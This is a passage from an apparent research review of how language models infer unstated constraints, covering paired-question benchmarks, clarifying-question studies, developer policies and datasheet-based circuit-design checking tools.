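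| Break the goal into steps | GPT-OSS-120B | −0.054 | +0.002 | −0.056 |
| Imagine the resource is unavailable | DeepSeek R1 | −0.003 | +0.308 | −0.311 |

Listing conditions made GPT-5.4 over-apply constraints more often and hardly changed how many it missed. The model was still missing more than half of the presence constraints, where the prompt should have helped most, but the prompt recovered very few of them. Li and colleagues are therefore not quite right that the model failed to improve because it was already near the maximum on Active questions. For DeepSeek R1, imagining that something was unavailable was much more harmful. The model began to answer as if the constraint nearly always applied, and a test with only Active questions would have shown almost no change.

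In the older set of 500 prompts, the total hides such effects. When Llama 4 Scout was told to list conditions first, the share of all prompts that it got right ten times out of ten rose from 51.2 to 57.8 percent. But on the basic questions with a hidden constraint, which the instruction was meant to help with, its score fell from 66.9 to 57.0 percent. Its score on the versions without the constraint rose from 28.4 to 58.2 percent, which more than made up for the loss.

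GPT-5.4 did better on both kinds of question in that older set, so the two experiments gave conflicting results on whether listing conditions helps it. They differ in the wording of the pairs, the form of the answers and the scoring, and Li and colleagues couldn't isolate the cause of the conflict. Their results don't directly contradict Jo's, because they tested neither the four-step instruction nor Claude Sonnet 4.5. A prompt can correct a particular model's answer to a particular question and still make little difference to how models handle hidden constraints in general.

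### Judges that know the constraint

Paired questions also reveal a problem with using language models as judges. Researchers often tell a judge what each question tests, and for convenience they may use the same description for both versions of a pair, even though it is wrong for the Removed version.

Li and colleagues measured the effect with 480 answers from CORE-100. Each answer was a choice between two options, so a simple program could determine which were correct. GPT-5.4 then judged the answers twice, first with the scenario's description, including the constraint from the Active version, and then with only the question, the correct answer and the model's response.

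Without the description, the judge agreed with the program on all 480 answers. With the description, it still agreed on all 360 answers from versions where the constraint applied, but on only 25 of the 120 Removed answers. It marked 95 of the 96 correct Removed answers as wrong, even though it could see the correct answer. A researcher who trusted those marks would have concluded that the models over-applied constraints almost every time.

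A mistake was to be expected because the judge had misleading instructions, but this one is surprisingly large. Human markers who know what a question tests could make the same mistake. Judges need either a separate description for each version or no description of the constraint.

### Newer models and repeated attempts

There seem to be no published results on these pairs for models released since July 2026. The closest evidence on simple questions comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, November 2026), which contains 544 questions that people find easy. They are grouped into 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change names, order or layout but keep the logic.

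The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. The stricter score counts a family only if a model answers all four of its questions correctly in each of four attempts, for 16 correct answers in total. The same five models averaged 85.8 percent on this score.

| Model | Single try | All 16 attempts at a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
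| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's failures were concentrated in a few questions. It completed 92.4 percent of the families, but would have completed only about 70 percent if each attempt had independently had a 2.2 percent chance of failing. Different models often failed on the same questions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of 18 models failed on the same variant, although they had little trouble with the other three questions. A test of a hidden constraint should therefore use several scenarios, because the wording of a single scenario can make a model look much worse than it is.

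These results concern consistency more than unstated constraints. Visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects in a picture, account for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and only seven of the 136 families test physical common sense or implied meaning. The variants also never remove a constraint, so a model that always chose the cautious option could still score well on some of them. Kelly and colleagues deliberately kept questions that earlier models had failed, so the error rates are probably higher than in everyday use.

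However, 8 percent of the wrong answers involved an error closely related to over-application: the model solved a familiar version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of reading what the question said. For instance, it gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle whose key constraint had changed. A model that has memorised the car-wash puzzle could make the same mistake if the car were already at the car wash, and only a Removed version would reveal it.

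Li and colleagues did not vary the amount of reasoning, and the study also suggests that this may matter. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, its score for completing families of mathematical and rule-following questions fell from 97.5 to 55.1 percent, while its score on visual questions fell by only 3 points. Inferring a constraint from text seems more like the mathematical and rule-following questions, so current models with plenty of reasoning might do considerably better on CORE-100 than the July results imply.

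### From errands to circuits

A model could go straight from "10 µF at the output" in a power supply request to an answer, much as it does from "50 metres away" in the errands. In both cases, the model has to account for what the number leaves out. It is reasonable to expect some of the same errors in engineering, but the rates could be very different.

An engineering request usually doesn't list the options. The car-wash question contains the word "drive", which may make the model more likely to consider the car. The power supply request doesn't mention a second capacitor or a switching converter, so the model has to come up with the better design as well as identify why it is better. That could make engineering constraints harder to infer. But a design takes many steps, and a model that calculates voltages and heat along the way has more chances to detect a problem.

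The engineering problems also require more specialized knowledge than the errands. It is common knowledge that a car has to be at the car wash, but many engineers have never heard of DC bias loss. Missing knowledge may explain why a model overlooks the loss, but it is very unlikely to explain a mistake about the car wash. The types of constraint don't match neatly either. A voltage rating resembles a capability constraint, since a part with too low a rating can't do the job. The ten models respected 92 percent of the capability constraints in the errands, yet Qwen3.5-plus put 10 V capacitors on a 36 V input.

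Many engineering constraints are also matters of degree. The car is either at the car wash or not, but a 22 µF capacitor provides enough capacitance as long as it keeps at least about 67 percent of its nominal value. An engineering version of the pairs would need one circuit clearly above such a limit and one clearly below it. Even then, a model could infer the constraint correctly and get the answer wrong by miscalculating.

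The two kinds of error also have different consequences. SBA weights them equally, which is better suited to studying reasoning than to choosing a tool. An unnecessary capacitor costs a few cents, while a missing voltage margin can destroy the board, so an engineer might sensibly prefer Claude Opus 4.6, which never missed a constraint in CORE-100, to the more selective DeepSeek R1. But excess caution adds up over a whole design, as it did in the converter with a 600 V transistor on a 36 V supply. An engineer choosing between models would therefore learn more from separate pA and pR scores than from a combined score.

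## When the missing fact has to be asked for

A model has to get case-specific facts, such as how hot a customer's enclosure gets, from the customer, a document or a measurement, because it can't work them out from engineering knowledge alone.

The behaviour of the load is another one. When the load suddenly draws more current, a switching converter takes a moment to respond, and the output capacitors supply the difference until it does. If the capacitors' own resistance is ignored, the output voltage falls by roughly

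sag = change in current × response time / capacitance

Suppose the converter takes 10 microseconds to respond and two 22 µF capacitors provide 17.5 µF. A load whose current jumps by 0.1 A lowers the output by 57 mV, and a radio whose current jumps by 0.4 A when it transmits lowers it by 229 mV. If both loads tolerate 100 mV, the same circuit works in one product and fails in the other. Mechanical parts can also depend on a missing fact. A bracket has to match the mounting holes of the customer's motor, so someone has to measure the motor or find its drawing.

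### Four ways to fill the gap

A model that lacks such a fact can ask for it, look it up, silently assume a value, or assume a value and say so. Looking it up is usually best if an agent can open the right file, because it doesn't interrupt anyone. When there is nothing to look up, a simple rule is to ask if

*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the assumption is wrong, *L* is the cost of a wrong assumption, and *c* is the cost of asking.

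In the two-stage supply described earlier, a switching converter feeds 6.2 V to the ADM7150 linear regulator, which dissipates 0.6 W at 0.5 A. On a crowded board with only 25 mm² of copper to cool it, the regulator has a thermal resistance of 165 °C per watt, so it runs 99 °C hotter than the surrounding air. Its limit is 150 °C, so the design works only in air below 51 °C. Air around a bench is cooler than that, but air in a sealed box in the sun may not be.

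Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 10 percent chance the air will be hotter than 51 °C, a failed batch of boards costs $2,000, and a question costs $30 in delay and the customer's time. Assuming it won't be that hot, without asking, has an expected cost of 0.10 × $2,000 = $200. That is more than $30, so the model should ask. Asking is worthwhile whenever the chance is above 30/2,000, or 1.5 percent.

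This rule leaves out a third option, stating the assumption, which is often cheaper than asking or staying silent. If reading "I assumed air below 51 °C" takes $2 worth of the customer's time, and customers catch a wrong assumption three times out of four before they order boards, the expected cost is $2 + *p* × 0.25 × $2,000.

| Chance of air above 51 °C | Assume silently | Assume and say so | Ask |
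|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $2 | $2.50 | $30 |
| 1% | $20 | $7 | $30 |
| 5% | $100 | $27 | $30 |
| 10% | $200 | $52 | $30 |

With these figures, asking is the cheapest choice only when the chance exceeds 5.6 percent. The result depends heavily on whether the customer reads the assumption. If customers caught only one wrong assumption in four, stating it would cost $77 at a 5 percent chance, and asking would be much cheaper. A model that lists the temperature among twenty assumptions, where the customer may miss it, therefore does little better than one that assumes it silently.

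If the board has room, an engineer can also add enough copper that there is no need to ask about the regulator's surroundings. With 500 mm² of copper, a square about 22 mm on a side, the thermal resistance falls to 68 °C per watt and the regulator works in air up to 109 °C. Other parts would reach their limits before that temperature.

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify Before You Draw*, wrote a similar trade-off into the design of ProCAD, a system that turns descriptions of mechanical parts into computer-drawn shapes. Its stated goal is to maximise

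reward = −(error in the shape) − λ × (cost of the conversation)

where λ sets how much accuracy a question must buy to be worth asking. In practice the team trained ProCAD to imitate example conversations, and the training formula doesn't contain λ. Someone running such a system would have to choose a value, and it should be lower for an aircraft bracket than for a desk toy.

### Noticing that something is missing

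The rule is useful only if the model notices the gap, chooses a question that would fill it, and uses the answer. Researchers have tested these steps in software, puzzles and mechanical drawing, but apparently not in circuit design.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested all three steps. It started with 500 real reports of problems in Python software that human reviewers had judged complete enough to act on. GPT-4o wrote a shortened version of each report that kept the technical terms but dropped most of the detail. GPT-4o also played the user, answering questions from the full report and saying so when the report didn't contain the answer.

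To test whether agents notice missing information, the team gave each agent either the full or the shortened report and recorded whether it asked any questions. The neutral instruction allowed questions if something was unclear, the moderate one told the agent to check that it had everything it needed, and the strong one described questions as critical to success. The last column below is the rate of needed questions minus the rate of needless ones, the same subtraction used for selectivity.

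| Model | Encouragement to ask | Asked about shortened reports | Asked about full reports | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Neutral | 56% | 8% | 48 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Strong | 82% | 3% | 79 points |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Moderate | 91% | 24% | 67 points |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Strong | 90% | 36% | 54 points |
| DeepSeek-v2 | Neutral | 69% | 30% | 39 points |
| DeepSeek-v2 | Strong | 6% | 4% | 2 points |
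| Llama 3.1 70B | Moderate | 91% | 95% | −4 points |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Any | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question, although it fixes software about as well as Claude Sonnet 4. Llama 3.1 asked about nearly everything, so you couldn't tell from its questions whether anything was missing. Encouraging the models to ask helped Sonnet 4, but it made Sonnet 3.5 ask more needless questions and, for some reason, made DeepSeek-v2 almost stop asking. An instruction that works well with one model may not work with another.

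The shortened reports were so much vaguer than the originals that a model could have done well on the test by asking a question whenever a report was brief. Real incomplete reports tend to keep more code and error messages, so their gaps would be harder to spot. However, the team counted only questions asked in the first three turns. The Claude Sonnet models often explored the code before asking, so some of their apparent misses may have been questions they asked later or facts they could find without asking.

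Huang and colleagues obtained a much more favourable result in August 2026 when they asked models directly how many facts a logic problem lacked. The models answered "none" for only 0.6 percent of the incomplete problems, probably in large part because asking how many facts are missing suggests that some are. When two or more facts were missing, however, the models gave the correct number less than half the time. A model that thinks only one fact is missing might ask about the enclosure's temperature and then start designing without knowing the load.

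### Choosing the question

*QuestBench* tests whether models can choose the right question. Li and colleagues removed one necessary fact from each problem and gave the model a list of questions, at least one of which would make the problem solvable if answered. The model only had to pick a correct question and never received the answer, so the test doesn't measure whether models can use it. Some of the planning problems, which involve stacking blocks, have "No questions needed" as the right choice, so they also test whether the model notices if a fact is missing.

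The team ran the tests between June 2024 and March 2025 on models such as GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives the best score by any model and the score of an ordinary search program that works through the possibilities ten steps deep.

| Type of problem | Average number of choices | Best model | Search program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in words | 3.5 | 94.1% | 100% |
| Arithmetic as equations | 3.5 | 99.3% | 100% |
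| Logic | 37.9 | 49.9% | 99.8% |
| Planning | 46.0 | 47.3% | 93.9% |

Part of the gap between arithmetic and the other problems comes from the longer lists, which make a lucky guess less likely. But weak reasoning doesn't fully explain the models' difficulty. When Li and colleagues kept only the logic problems that a model could solve with the missing fact restored, its score for choosing the question rose by at most about one percentage point. Planning scores rose more, though the best reached only 54 percent. In planning, the models also rarely chose "not sure" when they could.

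Choosing the question should be easy for a single engineering formula. The chip's temperature is the air temperature plus the power times the thermal resistance, so if only the air temperature is missing, that is clearly what to ask about. This resembles the arithmetic problems, and Huang and colleagues found that newer models solve those reliably even when several quantities are missing. A complete product has many more quantities that depend on one another, so choosing the question may be closer to the logic problems.

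Huang and colleagues test whether models notice that a fact is missing, choose the right fact to ask for and use the answer. Their 5,251 problems come from mathematics, logic, gene regulation, medicine and the game of 20 Questions, with up to four facts missing. In one test on the logic problems, the models had to pick the smallest set of facts that would settle the answer. No model, including GPT-5, got more than 40 percent of the sets exactly right when two facts were missing, or more than 20 percent when three were. Telling the models how many facts to look for helped only modestly.

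When a model's first question missed but its second asked for a needed fact, it usually recovered. For 12 of the 14 models, the rate of gathering enough information was within 5 percentage points of the rate when the first question was right. As the number of missing facts grew, the models that kept asking for longer did better. This correlation may arise because stronger models are better at both, but it fits the finding that models often stop asking too soon.

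Whether to ask everything at once is harder to decide. On the logic and gene problems, models generally gathered more of the necessary information when they spread the same number of questions over several turns. ProCAD instead puts all its questions in one message, because Yuan and colleagues assume that the user can answer any clear question correctly, so a second round isn't needed. An engineer who waits a day for each reply would also prefer one message.

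Whether a model should ask its questions together or one at a time depends on whether one answer changes the next question. The air temperature, the load's behaviour and the motor's hole spacing are separate facts, so a model can ask for all three together. But it should find out whether the enclosure is sealed before asking how fast a fan moves air. In medical problems, where an earlier finding determines which examination comes next, Huang and colleagues found that asking in the wrong order lowered the accuracy of the final answer even when the model eventually collected every necessary fact.

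A good question must also be one the user can answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues observed that DeepSeek-v2 asked about details of the code that a user often wouldn't know, while Llama 3.1 asked very general questions, such as whether any workarounds existed. Claude Sonnet 4 got about as much information from 4 questions per report as Qwen 3 Coder got from 6. A customer for a power supply, for example, may not know the air temperature inside the case but will know that the case hangs in a greenhouse. It would usually be better to ask where the product will be used and estimate the temperature from that.

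### Using the answer

To measure how much the answers helped, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave agents shortened reports, required them to ask questions, and compared their success rates with those of agents given the full reports. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of the success rate it had with full reports. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80 percent, DeepSeek-v2 59 percent and Llama 3.1 54 percent. Asking questions raised a model's success rate by up to 74 percent over working from the shortened report alone.

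These figures depend on both how good a model's questions are and how well it uses the answers. Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 extracted almost the same amount of information, yet Sonnet fixed 39.6 percent of the problems and Haiku 26.8 percent, partly because Sonnet is the better programmer. Qwen 3 Coder is a clearer example of a model failing to use an answer. When the simulated user told it which files to change, it sometimes searched the code to find them again.

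Huang and colleagues separated the two abilities more cleanly. They gave different models the same questions and answers from finished games of 20 Questions and asked them to name the hidden object. Some models identified it much more reliably than others.

Besides checking the final answer, Huang and colleagues record whether the facts that the model gathered were enough to determine it, because a model can be right without asking for the missing fact. In an earlier medical test, a 30-billion-parameter model answered correctly in 60 to 70 percent of cases from the incomplete description alone. In engineering, a model that assumes a room is at 25 °C without asking will produce a working design for every customer whose room is near that temperature.

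ProCAD offers the evidence closest to engineering design, and it too covers noticing, choosing and using. Yuan and colleagues started with complete descriptions of parts and had GPT-5-mini either remove an important dimension or give one feature two conflicting sizes. They kept a flawed description only if it made the drawn shape at least ten times less accurate. The test set has 2,469 descriptions, about half of them flawed according to the main text, though one table's caption calls them all ambiguous. GPT-5-mini also played the user.

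In the table, the question score measures whether the questions covered the missing information without extras, and the resolution score measures whether the corrected description fixed the problem. A language model judged both. The shape error measures the distance between the surfaces of the drawn part and the correct one.

| Asks the questions | Draws the part | Question score | Resolution score | Mean shape error | Median shape error | Unusable drawings |
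|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | – | 7.80 | 0.19 | 14.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 3.10 | 0.09 | 4.8% |
| ProCAD | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 4.0% |
| ProCAD | ProCAD | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.9% |

Adding a separate step for questions cut Claude's mean error by 60 percent. Replacing Claude with ProCAD as the questioner cut the error by another 73 percent, even though Claude still drew the parts. The medians hardly differ, so the remaining advantage comes from a few parts that were badly wrong. Those parts matter most in engineering, because one bad dimension can make a part unusable.

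ProCAD's questioner is a 7-billion-parameter model, much smaller than Claude. Before training, its resolution score was only about 0.66. Yuan and colleagues trained it on 6,063 examples in under ten minutes, so asking about missing dimensions seems fairly easy to teach. The skill is narrow, however, because the training examples had the same two kinds of flaw as the test.

Requests written by people were harder. When human annotators wrote the flawed descriptions and answered the questions, and CAD experts did the scoring, ProCAD's resolution score was 0.79 and Claude's was 0.70. The share of unusable drawings was 12.2 percent for both. The annotators could look up the right dimensions in the original description, but a real customer may give a wrong dimension or not know it, and then someone has to measure the mating part.

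### Looking before asking

Agents can often find a missing fact without asking anyone. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested this with 205 simulated phone tasks in which the agent could inspect settings and other information but couldn't question the user. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent notices that a fact is missing and uses what it finds, but not whether it can choose what to ask a person.

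In one task, the user wants to share a colleague's wireless earphones so that each of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud. Besides connecting the earphones, the agent has to deal with several problems the user doesn't mention. The phone plays different sound in each ear and its balance leans heavily to the right, so the agent has to check the audio settings, combine the channels and centre the balance. Changing that setting also pauses the podcast, so the agent has to start it again.

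An agent passed a task only if it met every requirement. GPT-5.2-pro did best among the 16 models, passing 48.3 percent of the tasks, while GPT-5 passed 44.9 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 passed 39.5 percent. On average, GPT-5.2-pro met 72.7 percent of the requirements in each task, so it often met some of the requirements in tasks it failed. Giving models more time to reason added at most about 1.5 percentage points.

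The pass rates are low partly by design. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter revised tasks until a model failed and discarded any that every leading model passed. Their results therefore don't show that agents miss half of all discoverable constraints in ordinary use, and are more useful for comparing models and finding out why agents fail. The researchers examined 156 partly successful attempts and found that one common cause of failure was acting on what the agent could already see without checking further.

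An engineering agent can make the same mistake by not opening an enclosure drawing that is in the folder. Opening the file takes computing time, and the drawing may be outdated, but the agent can reduce the risk of using an outdated drawing by naming the file it relied on.

### The cost of needless questions

If most requests are complete, even a modest rate of needless questions produces many of them. Suppose 10 of every 100 requests lack a fact worth asking for. A model that behaved as Claude Sonnet 3.5 did when strongly encouraged to ask questions would ask about roughly 9 of the 10 incomplete requests and 32 of the 90 complete ones, so more than three quarters of its questions would be needless. Claude Sonnet 4, with the same instruction, would ask about roughly 8 incomplete requests and 3 complete ones.

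At $30 each, 32 needless questions cost $960. That is worth spending if each of the 9 useful questions prevents a $2,000 mistake, but not if each prevents a $100 mistake. Questions can also do harm that is harder to measure in dollars. An agent left to work overnight may stop at its first question and have nothing finished by morning, and people who receive many pointless questions may start answering them carelessly.

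Most tests don't account for the burden of asking a question. Huang and colleagues treat every question as equally burdensome, though they acknowledge that in practice questions differ in effort, delay and risk. A customer can say in seconds whether a product is for indoor use, while measuring a load's current under all conditions may take an afternoon with an oscilloscope. ProCAD's question score penalises extra questions by number, regardless of how much trouble each would cause.

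### What developers want their models to do

The companies that train these models have published policies on unstated aims. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision of its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI wants models to understand people's intentions well enough to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". Those situations would include a customer not mentioning a voltage rating.

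According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision also has a new subsection on context, which explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people want. If a customer mentioned the greenhouse last week, the model shouldn't need to ask about it.

The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec included the guideline "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The model still has to decide when a question is appropriate, which is the hard part. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the October revision with its predecessor and considers them similar in philosophy and practice, so OpenAI's general preference has probably not changed much.

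Anthropic's policy is more detailed about what users leave unsaid. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith distinguish a user's immediate request from the final goal behind it and from "background desiderata", the unstated standards a response should meet. For example, a programmer probably doesn't want Claude to switch to another programming language. Because the final goal matters too, Claude should point out a second bug it notices while fixing the first, but not necessarily fix it. By the same reasoning, a model asked only to choose an output capacitor should mention that the regulator will overheat.

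Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and to "ask for clarification in cases of genuine ambiguity". Taken literally, "ambiguity" covers an unclear "10 µF" but not a missing air temperature, though they probably mean to include both. They also criticize Claude if it "asks clarifying questions more than necessary for simple agentic tasks".

Both companies describe intended behaviour, which their models don't always follow. OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), and Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude. The policies also give no way to weigh the burden of a question against the harm of a mistake. But Anthropic's warning about needless questions concerns simple tasks, and preparing a board for manufacture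 isn't one, so a brief question about the enclosure would probably be welcome.

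## Giving models datasheets, design rules and explicit models

Engineers can make an unstated constraint explicit before the design is fixed, instead of relying on a model to remember it or ask the right question. The Tsinghua workflow did this by putting derating rules in its program. Other systems give the model datasheets, check its work against rules, let it simulate the circuit, or have it write out the equations that the design must satisfy.

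Catching a mistake early saves a lot of money. *LLM-Driven, Datasheet-Aware Automated Hardware Compatibility Verification* (Qiao and Dick, 2026) cites an industry estimate that an average circuit board project needs 2.9 corrected versions after the first, at $44,000 each. But a model can only be given a constraint that someone has thought of, so the methods of supplying constraints differ mainly in who has to identify them.

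### Datasheets

A part's datasheet states many constraints that a request leaves out, such as the highest voltage the part can take. Dumont, Herbert and colleagues (2026), in *DRCY*, describe a system that compares a schematic with the datasheets of its parts. AllSpice, the company that employs them, sells it, and makers of autonomous vehicles and spacecraft already use it. When an engineer submits a schematic for review, DRCY works through five steps:

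1. A model sorts the parts into groups that work together, such as a regulator with its feedback resistors and capacitors.
2. The system finds each part's datasheet. A model picks out the pages on pins, ratings and recommended circuits, and condenses them into a summary.
3. Another model scores the summary out of ten. If the score is low, the system tries a different copy of the datasheet, up to five times, and keeps the best summary.
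4. Several runs of a reviewing model examine each group separately, using the schematic, the summaries and a checklist.
5. A final model combines the reviews. It gives more weight to findings that recur, and rechecks any that only one review reported.

A typical ten-page schematic takes less than 20 minutes.

The repeated reviews are a sensible response to the randomness of language models. If one review had a 40 percent chance of finding a fault, at least one of five independent reviews would find it 92 percent of the time. However, the reviews aren't independent, because they all use the same summaries. If the summary of a capacitor's datasheet omits DC bias loss, all five reviews will probably miss it. The scoring step might not catch the omission either. It gives 40 percent of the marks for covering pin functions, which hardly matter for a capacitor, and none of its four criteria specifically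 concerns how a part's value changes with voltage.

In the 5-volt supply, DRCY should be good at checking the feedback resistors, which Dumont and colleagues use as an example. It would probably also notice a capacitor with too low a voltage rating, since the summaries include maximum ratings. But the paper gives neither a detection rate nor a count of false alarms, and its demonstration uses a board with planted errors. Commercial use suggests customers find the system helpful, but it doesn't show how many faults they still have to find themselves.

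Qiao and Dick's system, DEVICES, works before anyone draws a schematic. The user supplies the datasheets and describes in words which parts connect. A model turns the description into a map of shared power lines, data lines and surroundings. For each connection, written criteria specify which properties to look up, how to compare them, and what to do if a datasheet omits one. The model finds the properties and writes a short program to do the arithmetic.

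The test covered seven designs with 34 datasheets totaling 1,210 pages. Qiao and Dick compared DEVICES with two simpler ways of using a model.

| What the model received | Constraints checked correctly |
|---|---|
| Complete datasheets | 14.9% |
| Complete datasheets and the written criteria | 62.7% |
| The criteria and only the relevant properties (DEVICES) | 97.5% |

The first row is close to a test of unstated constraints, because the model had all the facts but had to work out what to check. It often left out necessary checks, and it sometimes checked a requirement in one run and ignored it in the next. Telling it what to check raised the score by 48 percentage points, and finding the relevant facts for it added another 35. Even when told what to check, a model reading complete datasheets sometimes combined figures that don't belong together, such as the current limit of one kind of pin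 and the voltage limits of another.

The 14.9 percent figure probably understates the model's ability. To get credit, the model had to use the right properties, follow the right procedure and reach the right conclusion. Qiao and Dick wrote both the criteria and the answer key, and a model that reached a sound conclusion in a different way would have received no credit. They also used GPT-5.4, which newer models have since surpassed.

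DEVICES would approve the overheating regulator in the 5-volt supply. It calculates the power that a regulator draws as

power drawn = regulator's own consumption + load power / efficiency

A linear regulator's efficiency is roughly its output voltage divided by its input voltage, here 5/12, so it draws about 6 watts to supply the 2.5-watt load. The other 3.5 watts become the heat that would take the chip to 200 °C. The ADM7150 passes the checks on voltage and power capacity because it accepts 12 volts and can deliver 4 watts at 5 volts, but none of the published criteria compares the heat with the chip's temperature limit.

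DEVICES also reads only text, so it doesn't support switching regulators, whose datasheets usually show efficiency as graphs. DC bias loss usually appears as a graph too, so DEVICES would probably miss it even with a criterion for it.

### Rules that a program checks

*PCBSchemaGen* (Zou, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses datasheets to write rules that a program can check. A language model reads each chip's datasheet and assigns every pin one of 32 roles, such as supply, ground or feedback. It then fills in four kinds of rule, one of which forbids connecting a chip's supply pin to its ground pin.

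A second model writes the schematic as a short program. The checker looks for electrical faults, incompatible pins, missing supporting parts and incorrect circuit structure, and reports which pin is at fault. The model then has up to three chances to repair the design. In one example, the model connected a switching converter's inductor to the input supply instead of the switching point, then corrected the connection after the checker reported the error.

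Zou and colleagues tested how much each kind of help contributed, using 62 design tasks and Google's open-weight model Gemma-4-31B. A design passed if the checker accepted it.

| What Gemma-4-31B received | All tasks | Hardest 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No datasheet information | 26.8% | 2.0% |
| Datasheet information without pin roles | 77.6% | 36.1% |
| Full information, but only "pass" or "fail" after each attempt | 57.7% | 11.8% |
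| Full information, and the type of error | 60.4% | 13.3% |
| Full information, and the exact pin at fault | 81.3% | 47.1% |

Most of the improvement came from basic facts about the parts. A model can't wire a chip correctly if it doesn't know which pin is which, so the low score in the first row doesn't show that the model overlooked any constraints. Adding the pin roles raised the overall score by only 4 points but helped more on the hardest tasks. The exact error reports made a much bigger difference.

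The pass rate also depends on which rules the checker applies. When Zou and colleagues kept only the basic electrical checks, the pass rate on easy tasks rose from 88.1 to 98.3 percent because the checker no longer caught other faults. With the complete set of rules, the checker's verdicts agreed well with those of a designer with more than ten years' experience. Without seeing the checker's verdicts, the designer rejected 10 of the 150 schematics it had accepted and accepted 4 of the 150 it had rejected.

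The researchers also used the prompt to give the model some constraints directly, instructing it to place a 100 nF capacitor at every chip's power pins and to check each part's voltage rating against both the input and the output. As with the Tsinghua workflow's derating rules, the model didn't have to infer these constraints.

The checker doesn't seem to enforce the instruction about voltage ratings. The sample code gives each capacitor a value and a package size but no voltage rating, so there is no rating to check against the circuit's voltages. Qwen3.5-plus's 10 V capacitors on a 36 V input could therefore pass. Zou and colleagues also state that the checker doesn't assess heat or simulate how the circuit behaves. GPT-5.4 passed 94 percent of the tasks, but the designs that passed could still include a regulator that overheats.

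*pcbGPT* relies less on fixed rules. A program first checks for faults such as unconnected pins, and then a language model reviews the schematic using summaries of the datasheets. The system makes these summaries from page images as well as text, so it could in principle read a graph of bias loss. The paper reports no test without the summaries, so their contribution is unknown.

Four models each attempted 20 design tasks five times, and a human grader judged that 115 of the 400 results did not work. A supporting part was missing, unnecessary or of the wrong kind in 59 percent of these failures, and had the wrong value or rating in 34 percent. The best model, GPT-5.3-Codex, failed in 8 percent of its attempts.

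One task was to design a 12 V to 5 V switching converter around a particular chip. Thirteen of the 20 attempts failed, eight of them with wrong part values. The request asked for "the supporting components needed for normal operation", which is a strong hint, but it didn't give the load current, which is needed to calculate the heat and choose the inductor properly. The paper lists heat and the combined effect of tolerances among the things the system doesn't cover.

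The automatic scoring could also penalise a model that allowed for DC bias loss. A design counted as correct only if it matched a reference circuit exactly, apart from parts the reference marked as optional and a few other allowable variations. A model that added a second output capacitor would therefore fail unless the reference permitted one. The human grader was slightly more lenient and accepted ten designs that the automatic comparison had rejected.

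### Simulation with datasheets

A simulator can show a model how its changes affect a circuit. *Evaluating LLM-based Workflows for Switched-Mode Power Supply Design* (Nau, Krummenauer and Zimmermann, 2025), a study from Bosch and the University of Stuttgart, combined SPICE simulation with datasheet search. The researchers wrote 269 tasks in which a model had to modify a converter, usually to reach a target value.

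In one task, the model has to change the ripple in the inductor current to 100 mA. The request includes the circuit but not the chip's reference voltage or switching frequency, so the model has to find these in the datasheet. They are 0.6 V and 2.25 MHz. With feedback resistors of 187 and 59 kΩ and an input of 5.5 V, the calculation is

output voltage = 0.6 V × (1 + 187/59) = 2.5 V

inductance = 2.5 V / (2.25 MHz × 0.1 A) × (1 − 2.5/5.5) = 6.1 µH

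The model then changes the inductor and simulates the circuit to check the result. The simulation is essential in some of the other tasks, because the datasheet's equations are only approximate.

Nau and colleagues found that GPT-4o was poor at reading simulation results. When they asked it to measure the ripple in five simulated signals, it got two right when given the raw numbers and one when given the plotted curves. They therefore wrote small programs that measure quantities such as ripple, average voltage and start-up time and report them as text. Newer models probably read graphs better, but this result is still a reason to be cautious about any system that depends on a model reading a bias curve.

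The share of tasks solved rose from 15 percent to 91 percent. Part of the improvement came from replacing GPT-4o with o3, which reasons before it answers, so the increase doesn't measure the effect of simulation alone. It is also weak evidence of whether models infer constraints, because each task states what the circuit has to do, and the model only has to look up the missing facts and reach the target.

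For the 5-volt supply, these tools would reveal a wrong output voltage, and excessive ripple if the model measured it. They would miss the capacitance lost under DC bias, because the simulated capacitors keep their nominal value. The study also leaves out heat.

### Equations that a designer can correct

A language model can also write the constraints itself, in a form that an engineer can read and correct. Wilhelm, Zhou and Napp (2026) tried this with GPT-5.5 in *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design*. The task was to choose motors, batteries and other parts from catalogues for two robots, a small quadcopter and a wheeled robot that follows a line on the floor.

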